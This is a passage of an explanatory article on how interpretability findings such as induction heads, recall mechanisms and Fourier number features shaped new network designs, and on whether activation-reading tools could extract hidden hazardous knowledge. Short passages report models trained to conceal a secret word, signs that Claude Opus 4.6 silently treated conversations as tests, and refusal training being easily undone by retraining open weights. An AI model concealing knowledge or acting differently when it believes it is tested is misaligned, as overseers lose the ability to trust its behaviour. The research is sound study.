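# Using interpretability to design better neural networks, and the risk that it exposes dangerous knowledge

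## What interpretability can see, and what an inductive bias is

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of a trained neural network by examining its internal computation. Engineers choose the network's architecture, which is the plan of operations and connections fixed before training, along with the data and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large language model. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes down the rules that those weights carry out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an interpretability gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

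Much of the research that tries to close this gap aims to monitor AI systems and make them safer. The same understanding might also help engineers build better networks. It might also reveal knowledge that a network contains but does not output, including hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Has interpretability led to better architectures, and could its tools extract hazardous knowledge from a model? Both answers depend on what researchers can see inside a network and what those observations establish.

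### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one in a learned table. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps and updates for each position in the text. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel through which all the parts of the model exchange information.

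The running vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the running vector. If h stands for the running vectors as they enter a layer, and some routine rescaling is left aside, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations.

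Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. The head multiplies the query at the current position by the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then converts the products into weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. The head uses them to average the values, which contain the information to be moved, then multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the running vector at the current position.

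The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the running vector into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and compresses the list back to the vector's original length. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads mostly route and combine information, while feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

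Each block only adds to the running vector, so at any depth the vector equals its starting value plus everything earlier blocks added. A researcher can therefore isolate a single head's contribution, or disable the head and measure what the model loses. Disabling a component this way is called ablation.

### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples doesn't determine what a learner should answer for a new one, so the answer also depends on the learner's inductive bias. In a neural network, this is whatever in the architecture or training makes the network learn some solutions more readily than others from the same data. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) gives a formal definition that goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. For a learning algorithm A and training data D, the inductive bias of A is a minimal set of assumptions B such that, for every input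 x, the prediction A(x, D) can be deduced from B, D and x.

For example, suppose a layer takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, 1,024 in all, and has to produce a grid of the same size that marks vertical edges. In a fully connected layer, every output number depends on every pixel through a separate weight. This requires 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, plus 1,024 constant offsets, for a total of 1,049,600 parameters. A convolution instead slides a small window, say 3 by 3, across the image and applies the same nine weights at every position. With one offset, it has 10 parameters. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the fully connected layer needs 16,781,312 parameters, while the convolution still needs 10.

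The fully connected layer can compute anything the convolution can. Setting nearly all of its million weights to zero and repeating the same nine in every row would turn it into the convolution. The layers differ in how easily they learn that computation. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) describes the bias of a fully connected layer as very weak and names two assumptions built into a convolution: locality (nearby pixels belong together) and translation invariance (the same rule applies everywhere). If all the edges in the training images lie in the upper half, a convolution will still detect edges in the lower half, but the fully connected layer has separate weights there and no examples of edges to train them on. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) puts the extra data that the fully connected layer needs at a factor on the order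 of N², which grows with the square of the image's size.

A bias can also be wrong for the task. On a scanned form, a tick means different things in different boxes, but a convolution responds to it in the same way wherever it appears, so later layers have to tell the boxes apart. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that some set of preferences is necessary to generalise at all, and that any learning algorithm will do better on some kinds of data and worse on others.

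The same work lists attention's inductive bias as permutation equivariance, which means that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. Apart from the rule that a position receives information only from earlier ones, attention has no built-in preference for neighbouring words, so designers have to supply word order separately. Older models add a position vector at the input, while most current ones apply positional information to the queries and keys (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). A transformer still has to learn from data that the previous word matters. Interpretability can help here by showing which operations networks use layers and training time to learn, so that engineers can consider building them into the architecture.

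### The induction head

The best-studied operation of this sort is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head raises the probability that B comes next.

Two heads in different layers produce the effect. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the running vector at B contains both B and a record that A preceded it. The later one, the induction head, forms a query from the current token at the final A and compares it with keys computed from the records of preceding tokens. The position of B scores highest because its preceding token was A. The head then copies B's identity to the final A, which makes B a more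 likely next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because the later head uses the earlier head's output, and heads within one layer run in parallel. One-layer models learn only a cruder rule, in which a token somewhere earlier in the text makes a certain continuation of the current token more likely. An induction head works even on repeated strings of random tokens, because it doesn't rely on a stored table of word pairs. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely to come next.

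It is harder to tell how much of a large model's ability depends on this circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from earlier text, as the difference in error between the 50th and the 500th token. It appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the timing of in-context learning shifted with them. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

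That caution was justified. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes the task that a few worked examples in the prompt illustrate. Few heads are of both kinds, but the two properties are correlated, so removing heads of one kind can easily remove some of the other. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy on such tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it severely. Induction heads mattered more on the older measure, which is how much the model's error falls over the course of a text, in all but the smallest models, although the difference narrowed with size.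 Many function-vector heads also start out in training as induction heads, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the function-vector one.

This result complicates network design because engineers have since built architectures around tests of this recall skill. Better recall may improve one measure of in-context learning but barely affect another.

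### Tools that read activations

Elhage and colleagues found the induction head by studying weight matrices and attention patterns. Other methods use activations to describe what a model represents. These read-out tools matter most for extracting knowledge, and four of them recur.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property in recoverable form. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand and supply labelled examples.

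The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the running vector at an intermediate layer to get the tokens the model would predict if computation stopped there. It needs no training, but it yields only single tokens, and intermediate vectors may not be in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers use it because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it misleading to interpret neurons one by one. A person or another model still has to work out what each direction represents.

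An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in ordinary words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at Anthropic, in which a second model reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, but the descriptions sometimes contained false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty.

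Fluent descriptions of a model's activations can be less reliable than they seem. In one standard test, a verbaliser answers factual questions from another model's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that received the original text and no activations. The Llama model averaged 64% correct over six kinds of fact, the same as a verbaliser trained for the task, while an untrained method averaged 38%. In further experiments where the verbaliser and the other model knew different things, the verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge. A striking disclosure from a verbaliser may therefore reveal nothing about the model under study.

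There is a further gap between information that is present in activations and information that the model uses. A successful probe demonstrates presence, and the property may be a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer reads. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts from the activation h the part that lies along it:

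h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The researcher then runs the rest of the model from h̃. If performance drops, the removed information probably contributed, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If performance stays the same, the model may not have used the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

An engineer who wants to build a mechanism into a new architecture needs evidence that the original model uses it, because copying a by-product gains nothing. Someone trying to extract a hazardous fact only needs the model to contain it, whether or not the model ever uses it. Probes are of limited help with extraction, because whoever trains one must already know the right answers for the training examples. A verbaliser does not have this limit, which is one reason its reliability matters so much.

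### Stated, hidden and new knowledge

People use the word "know" in several senses when they talk about models. A model states some of its knowledge when a user asks an ordinary question. It may also have hidden knowledge, which is information that someone can recover from its internals but that it does not reliably state, either because it was trained to withhold the information or because it fails to produce a fact that its activations contain. Finally, a model may have learned regularities from its data that no person has yet described.

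*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a harmless example of withholding, using models that researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. Verbalising the difference between these models' activations and those of the original models recovered the word for most of them. The experimenters could score the result because they knew the word, but often nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 represented some conversations as tests without saying so. They could check this only indirectly, for instance by making the conversations more realistic and observing that the signs became rarer. When knowledge is new to people, there is no known answer to check it against, so confirming it takes an experiment or an expert.

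Hidden knowledge includes more than what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which can be accessed from a model's internal states but not through prompting. If a model refuses to give a fact under one wording of a prompt but gives it under another, that fact is hidden, but nobody needs interpretability to get it.

Every tool described above requires white-box access, the ability to inspect and change a model's weights and activations. Black-box access gives only inputs and outputs. Only the developer of a closed model and those it admits have white-box access, while anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can download the files and inspect them. Anthropic's researchers could apply their verbaliser to Claude before its release, but outsiders cannot repeat that work. The same team published its training code and finished verbalisers for popular open models. Verbalisers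 do not transfer well between model families. One that Li and colleagues built from one family to read another scored between 0 and 20% on the six kinds of fact. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that they do carry over to lightly retrained versions of the same model, which reduces the work of reading the many variants that people make from one open release.

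*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls it reasonable to assume that developers may have white-box access to a model while users may not. Open weights remove that difference, but they also make interpretability less necessary for some misuse. The review cites evidence that training a model to refuse harmful requests changes it only shallowly and that further training can easily undo the change. If so, someone who has the weights can retrain the model to give answers it was withholding, which is simpler than using interpretability to extract them. Tools that read out a model's knowledge would add most where the model fails to produce knowledge it contains even when nothing in its training discourages it from doing so.

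The review sets out five goals for the field: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour, improving how they run and train, and extracting latent knowledge from them. Better design falls under the fourth goal, where the review mostly describes future possibilities, such as skipping computation that does not change the output or building components that learn structures people understand better. The review presents extraction as a benefit to science and calls it microscope AI, which means training a network on a body of data and then examining the network to see what it learned. It discusses hazardous knowledge elsewhere, as something to remove from models by unlearning. Sharkey and colleagues add that most scientists cannot yet use microscope AI, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject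 itself, but that automation may change this.

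## Small synthetic tests and the designs that came from them

A synthetic task is an artificial problem that tests one skill in isolation, such as recalling a value paired with a key. Researchers can train many small models on such a task in a few hours, which lets them compare architectures before paying for a large training run. Some of these tasks imitate a mechanism that interpretability researchers found in trained transformers, and they have led to several new network components. However, some models have passed such tests but lacked the skill on ordinary text.

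### Blending the attention keys

Olsson and colleagues changed an architecture in order to test their theory of induction heads, not to build a better model. They removed the need for a previous-token head by mixing each key with the one before it:

k′(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

Here k(j) is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If s is close to 0 and the text runs A B … A, the key at B is nearly the same as A's key, so a query for A selects B directly and one layer is enough.

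The theory predicted that one-layer models with blended keys would acquire in-context learning and that deeper models might acquire it sooner, and both happened. Olsson and colleagues rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute. The result is still interesting to a designer because one extra parameter per head replaced a separate head in an earlier layer.

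Learning that step can also take a long time. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal recall problem and found that the training time needed for an induction head to appear grows with the square of the context length.

### Why a fixed memory fails at recall

Recall became a central concern in architecture design because attention takes a lot of memory and computation. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text, and the computation needed to process the whole text grows with the square of that length. Linear models avoid both problems by summarising the past in a fixed-size memory.

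Linear attention is a simple example. It stores a key k and a value v by adding the matrix vkᵀ to a running total S, and it looks up a query q by computing Sq:

S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Sq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …

A lookup therefore returns the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query. In a small example with two-dimensional keys and single-number values, S is a row of two numbers. Storing 4 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1) gives S = (4, 0) + (0, 7) = (4, 7). The query (1, 0) then returns 4 and the query (0, 1) returns 7. Recall is exact because the keys are orthogonal. Their dot product is zero, so neither query picks up the value stored under the other key.

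In two dimensions, no third key can be orthogonal to both of the first two. Storing 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8) adds (3, 4) to S, making it (7, 11). The first key then returns 7, the second returns 11 and the third returns 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 11 = 13. All three answers are wrong, and the first key returns the value that belongs to the second.

Ordinary attention keeps the three pairs separate and can put more weight on the best match. If it multiplies each match by ten before turning the matches into weights, the same lookups return 4.02, 6.76 and 5.22. Practical linear models have many more dimensions, and some fade or overwrite old entries, but a long text can contain far more pairs than any fixed-size memory has dimensions.

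### H3 and its two tests

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, worked on state-space models, a family of linear models that comes from control theory. A state-space layer keeps a memory vector x and updates it with each new input u to produce an output y:

x(i) = A x(i − 1) + B u(i)

y(i) = C x(i) + D u(i)

These models did worse than transformers on language, and Fu and colleagues used two synthetic tasks to find out why. In the first, a special marker appears in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed the marker the first time. In the second, associative recall, the string lists pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 and ends with one of the keys, and the model must output the value paired with that key. If the key is a, the answer is 2. Fu and colleagues chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had linked such skills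 to in-context learning.

Two-layer attention models scored 100% on both tasks. A state-space model called S4D scored 35.6% and 86.0%, and another, Gated State Spaces, scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Guessing would give 5% and 25%. Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state-space models could not reliably remember a token that follows a particular event or compare tokens far apart.

Their new layer, H3, supplies these abilities with two state-space layers and some multiplication. In one of them, A is a shift matrix, which moves each entry of the memory down a place, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b]. Its memory is thus a list of the most recent inputs. In the other, A is diagonal, which allows the layer to hold on to something for the rest of the text. With queries Q, keys K and values V as in attention, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the simplest version computes

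output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". When the model reaches "3", the shift layer supplies the key of the previous token, "a", and the inner multiplication stores "3" in the diagonal layer's memory. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q retrieves the stored value. The shift layer does what a previous-token head does in a transformer, and the two multiplications do the matching. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

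The gain carried over to real text, at least in part. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On a collection of web pages, H3 with about 125 million parameters reached 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6. The attention layers probably account for much of that result, because Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8.

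### The skill that the first tests missed

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that recall still separated H3 from attention, even though H3 had solved the associative recall test almost perfectly. They pretrained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, covering attention and several gated convolutions, a class in which they include H3. A gated convolution combines tokens with a filter that spans the text and then multiplies the result by another function of the input.

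They then sorted the tokens of ordinary text by whether recall would help predict them. A token counted as a recall case if it completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same text but was rare in the training data, like the second "Rice" in an article about Tim Rice. These cases made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap to attention. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, better than the 3.43 of a gated convolution called Hyena with 1.4 billion parameters.

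The 82% is an average over quite different models. Recall cases explained all or nearly all of the gap for Hyena and for RWKV, another architecture, but 88% for a smaller H3 model and 66% for a larger one. The rule for identifying recall cases is crude, since it misses recall that depends on a paraphrase. The basic pattern is still hard to dispute. On recall cases, the smaller H3 model had a perplexity of 6.75, compared with 2.16 for attention, while on other tokens the two were almost equal, at 12.60 and 12.45.

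Arora and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the synthetic test. Earlier versions had one query, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls, at unpredictable distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. Their replacement, multi-query associative recall, lists pairs such as A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and then queries the keys in a different order, with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every length they tried, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when the vector had at least as many numbers as the text had tokens.

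Their explanation is that a gated convolution uses the same filter for every input, whereas the distance between a key and its repetition varies from one text to the next. Attention computes a new pattern for each input. To test this, they took a minimal gated convolution and added attention to three layers, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. At about 360 million parameters, perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a full attention model. Adding attention at random positions instead raised it to 12.94. This control makes the case much stronger, because it shows that the improvement depended on adding attention at the repeated tokens.

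### Based, and the price of memory

The same group (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) then proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that any model that reads a text once from left to right needs memory that grows at least in proportion to the text's length to solve multi-query recall exactly. Better engineering can help a model make better use of a given amount of memory, but it cannot remove this limit.

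The Based architecture combines two efficient kinds of attention. Linear attention covers the whole text but is poor at precise operations such as finding the previous token. It approximates ordinary attention using the first terms of a series, exp(x) ≈ 1 + x + x²/2, so the model can keep running sums instead of every key and value. Ordinary attention over a sliding window of 64 tokens handles local comparisons exactly but cannot reach further back. Designers can adjust the sizes of the two parts to get more recall by using more memory.

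The table compares models with about 1.3 billion parameters that Arora and colleagues trained on the same 10 billion tokens. SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract information from documents, and SQuAD is a reading-comprehension test. Mamba is a state-space model whose updates depend on the input.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | Tokens generated per millisecond |
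|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 42.0 | 73.2 | 36.2 | 0.99 |
| Based | 7.43 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 24.28 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 25.69 |

Based beats Mamba by an average of 6.22 points on the three recall tests and generates text about 24 times as fast as the transformer, but the transformer scores three times as high as Based on FDA. Overall perplexity barely reflects this difference, which is why a test of a single skill was useful.

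### Looking inside for the missing recall

None of this work had examined how the trained models performed recall. A different group, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), did so with interchange interventions in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They ran a small model on a list of 32 key-value pairs, then corrupted the key that the query referred to, which made the model answer wrongly. They then replaced one activation in the corrupted run with the matching activation from the intact run and checked whether the right answer came back. If restoring the activation at the value's position brings the answer back, the first layer must have stored the key beside the value, as induction requires. If only restoring the activation at the query's position does so, the first layer has already found the answer by itself.

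Attention and Based answered almost perfectly and used induction. Mamba gave the right answer a probability of about 90% at best, and performed the task in a single layer. H3 never gave it more than 2%. H3 had solved associative recall in 2022 with a vocabulary of 10 tokens, but this version of the task had 8,192.

Mamba's success came from an unexpected component, the short convolution at the start of each layer. This small filter by default mixes a token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues narrowed the filter to a single token, Mamba could no longer learn the task, but with a two-token filter it could. Further interventions showed that the convolution carries the key's information forward, while the state-space part only retrieves it. Much like Olsson's blended keys, the convolution gives each position access to the one before it.

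*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports a similar search in full-size pretrained models, which found a two-stage mechanism called gather-and-aggregate. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head condenses each answer option into the vector at the option's last token. A later aggregate head selects the one needed from these summaries and passes it on. Both transformers and state-space models do this, but state-space models blur the boundaries between options and need more heads to do the same work.

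In one experiment, they cut Meta's Llama 3.1 8B down to about 4 billion parameters and left a single head in each of the last two layers. The smaller model scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but didn't change scores on tests of factual knowledge. The drop was partly due to the pruning, which left no other heads in those layers to take over. In the complete model, recall from a made-up dictionary of 20 entries fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

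An experiment by Bick and colleagues is more useful for design. They trained state-space layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one. The resulting model kept most of Llama's score on knowledge tests (64% against 69%) but scored only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then put the original attention layers back, one at a time. Most of these swaps had no effect or made the model worse. Restoring the layer with the strongest aggregate heads raised the MMLU score to 50%, and two heads from that layer produced the whole gain.

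*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) turns this into a method for building models. The method identifies the gather-and-aggregate heads in a transformer, keeps only those and replaces the rest with state-space layers. The resulting hybrid matches the accuracy of earlier hybrids with far fewer attention heads and less memory. The remaining attention heads do not do all the retrieval, since removing a few of the state-space heads still affects it.

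The two 2025 studies disagree about whether transformers and state-space models recall in the same way. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found different mechanisms, whereas Bick and colleagues found one mechanism that state-space models carry out less well. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's use of models with up to three layers, trained on artificial data. They consider such models useful for learning what an architecture can express, but warn that real language models may use different mechanisms.

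### Whether a behavioural diagnosis counts as interpretability

Most of the work from H3 to Based could have been done without reading a network's activations, so it isn't interpretability if the term requires looking at internal computation. Fu and colleagues scored models on tasks, and *Zoology* sorted prediction errors and proved theorems about what an architecture can compute.

How much H3 owes to interpretability remains in dispute. The induction head gave designers a reason to think that recall matters for language and a picture of the steps involved, and H3's shift layer follows those steps closely. However, researchers had used associative recall to test neural networks long before anyone described an induction head, so designers might have used the task even without interpretability research.

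Using only behavioural tests, *Zoology* found a remedy that closed nearly all of the gap. But such tests could not have revealed that Mamba's recall depends on a small convolution, or which two heads to keep when replacing the rest of a transformer. Those findings came from interventions on trained networks, and the design of the 2026 hybrid follows directly from one of them.

### Numbers as positions on a circle

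Arithmetic offers a cleaner case, because the new component came from an observation about a model's internals. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after further training on sums such as 15 + 93. The model answered 99.74% of new problems correctly. The logit lens showed that some components raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2. If the answer was even, for example, every even number scored higher.

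A Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths, showed how the model adds. Long waves give the approximate size of the answer, and short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, narrow it to an exact number. For 15 + 93, the long waves add weight to numbers near 108, a wave of period 2 adds weight to even numbers, and one of period 10 adds weight to numbers ending in 8. Adding the five strongest waves is enough to single out 108. When Zhou and colleagues filtered out selected waves, they found that the feed-forward blocks mainly supply the long waves and the attention blocks the short ones, and that the model needs both.

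The same network trained on sums from scratch showed no sign of the short waves and was less accurate. Giving it a pretrained model's number embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each number token) raised its accuracy on new problems to 100%. This suggests that the missing inductive bias was the representation of numbers, which a designer can supply directly.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, did exactly that. Their Fourier number embedding turns each number x into points on circles, one circle for each digit:

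φ(x, T) = ( cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T) )

The period T is the amount by which x must grow to go once around the circle. For 4.17 the periods are 10, 1 and 0.1:

- With T = 10, the number 4.17 lies 0.417 of the way round, at about 150°, which gives (−0.87, 0.50).
- With T = 1, only the remainder 0.17 matters. It lies at 61°, which gives (0.48, 0.88).
- With T = 0.1, the remainder is 0.07, or 0.7 of a turn. It lies at 252°, which gives (−0.31, −0.95).

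These six numbers determine 4.17 to two decimal places. The angles give the remainders 4.17, 0.17 and 0.07. Subtracting each remainder from the one before gives 4 and 0.1, with 0.07 left over, so the digits are 4, 1 and 7. A single large circle would not be enough in practice because close values would be hard to tell apart. With T = 10, the points for 4.17 and 4.18 are only 0.36° apart, but with T = 0.1 they are 36° apart.

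The model receives these values, padded with zeros, instead of the several tokens a long number normally takes. To produce a number, it outputs two values for each digit, and the system picks the best-fitting of ten evenly spaced points on a circle. This format suits addition because adding two numbers adds their angles.

On the addition of six-digit decimals, a model using the embedding reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples. Models with conventional number tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. The embedding was also the only method Zhou and colleagues tested that made no errors on more than 100,000 problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication. They trained these models from random weights only on arithmetic, so we can't infer from the savings how much a general language model would gain. The design also combines several changes, including using one token for each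 number and reading out each digit separately. Unlike GPT-2-XL, it uses only powers of ten as periods and leaves out 2 and 5.

Other papers have questioned both the embedding and the observation behind it. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) agrees that the encoding makes addition simple, but finds it unsuitable by a wider list of criteria for number formats. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of several very different architectures, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The waves can be present even when the embeddings are too noisy for a linear classifier to sort numbers by their remainders, so finding waves in an embedding is weak evidence that a model can use them. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 2024 study, which also removed waves and transplanted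 embeddings, and found that both changed how well the model could add.

### Canon layers and the limits of small tests

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument for synthetic tasks. Academic groups commonly compare architectures by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At this scale, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 percentage points, so a reported gain of 2 points may be due to chance. The models also fail the simplest two-step reasoning. When they are told the birth years of three people, and that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, they can only guess the second group's birth years.

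Allen-Zhu's alternative is a set of five synthetic tasks, each for one skill. The task for reasoning depth requires a model to follow a chain of up to 16 links and name the end point without writing down any steps. The task for breadth requires it to list everything that a given item in a network depends on, in a valid order. A third task measures how many bits of invented biographies a model can store per parameter, a fourth tests nested arithmetic with remainders, such as ((a × b) + (c − d)) mod 23, and a fifth tests hierarchical language structure. Allen-Zhu leaves out associative recall because small, shallow networks can solve it, which makes it a poor test of what depth adds.

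These tasks led to the Canon layer, which adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀ ⊙ h(t) + w₁ ⊙ h(t − 1) + w₂ ⊙ h(t − 2) + w₃ ⊙ h(t − 3)

The weights w are learned, and designers can insert the layer before or inside the attention and feed-forward blocks. The layer is useful because, as with the induction head, a transformer has no direct path between neighbouring tokens within a layer and so uses attention even to note the previous word. On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers increased the reasoning depth of transformers two to four times and their breadth by about 30%. They increased the reasoning depth of gated linear attention from one step to four. Mamba2 already contains a similar component, a short convolution, and its performance fell to the level of gated linear attention when this was removed. This agrees with what Arora,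 Rathi and colleagues found inside Mamba.

When both had Canon layers, linear models reasoned to only a quarter to half the depth that transformers reached. Their memories were far larger than the tasks required, so fixed memory size does not fully explain the gap. Allen-Zhu attributes it to small errors in storing and retrieving information, which accumulate because each lookup after the first starts from a slightly wrong answer.

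The value of a small synthetic test depends on which skills its designers choose to measure. Allen-Zhu excludes arithmetic with large numbers because a model can use a Python interpreter for it, which would mean the Fourier embedding solves a problem that hardly needs solving. The embedding's inventors reply that a model without a proper grasp of numbers will also struggle with physics or quantitative reasoning. Synthetic tests can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what people will need models to do.

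Such tests also cannot predict how large an improvement will be in a real model. A synthetic dataset can supply unlimited examples at the right difficulty, whereas ordinary text may contain too few for the model to learn the skill. When Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on real text, Canon layers raised gated linear attention to the level of Mamba2, as the small tests had suggested. The large gains in reasoning depth could not appear, because every model still failed at two-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu's preliminary runs with up to 8 billion parameters agree with the synthetic results, but only training at that scale or beyond can show whether the advantage lasts.

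## Large pretraining comparisons of local mixing and attention gates

A design that helps small models on artificial tasks may not help a large model, which may learn the same skill without it from trillions of training tokens. To find out, researchers have to pretrain the same large model with and without the new component, which can cost $100,000 a run. They have done this for Canon layers, which mix each token with its neighbours, and for attention gates, which can switch off a head's output.

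Researchers sometimes arrive at such designs by working out why a trained network behaves oddly and designing a component based on that explanation. In other cases, they compare many variants, keep the best and look for the reason afterwards. Either approach can produce a better network, but interpretability can only have suggested the design if the explanation came first.

### Canon layers at up to 8 billion parameters

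Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers at scale in a second paper, releasing the code and results by December 2025, before finishing the paper itself. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen are transformers built like Meta's Llama, and 48 are linear models. Four of the smallest transformers were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and all the other models on 1 trillion.

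As in the small tests, a Canon layer takes a weighted sum of each token's vector and the three before it, then adds that sum to the token's vector. Suppose one entry of the vector is 2, 0, 1 and 3 at four successive tokens, and its weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, starting from the current token and going backwards. At the last token the sum is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, so the entry rises from 3 to 5. The transformers in this study have Canon layers in four places: before the attention block, after its query, key and value matrices, before the feed-forward block, and inside the feed-forward block. Together they add 5.5 million parameters, or 0.07%, to the 8-billion-parameter model.

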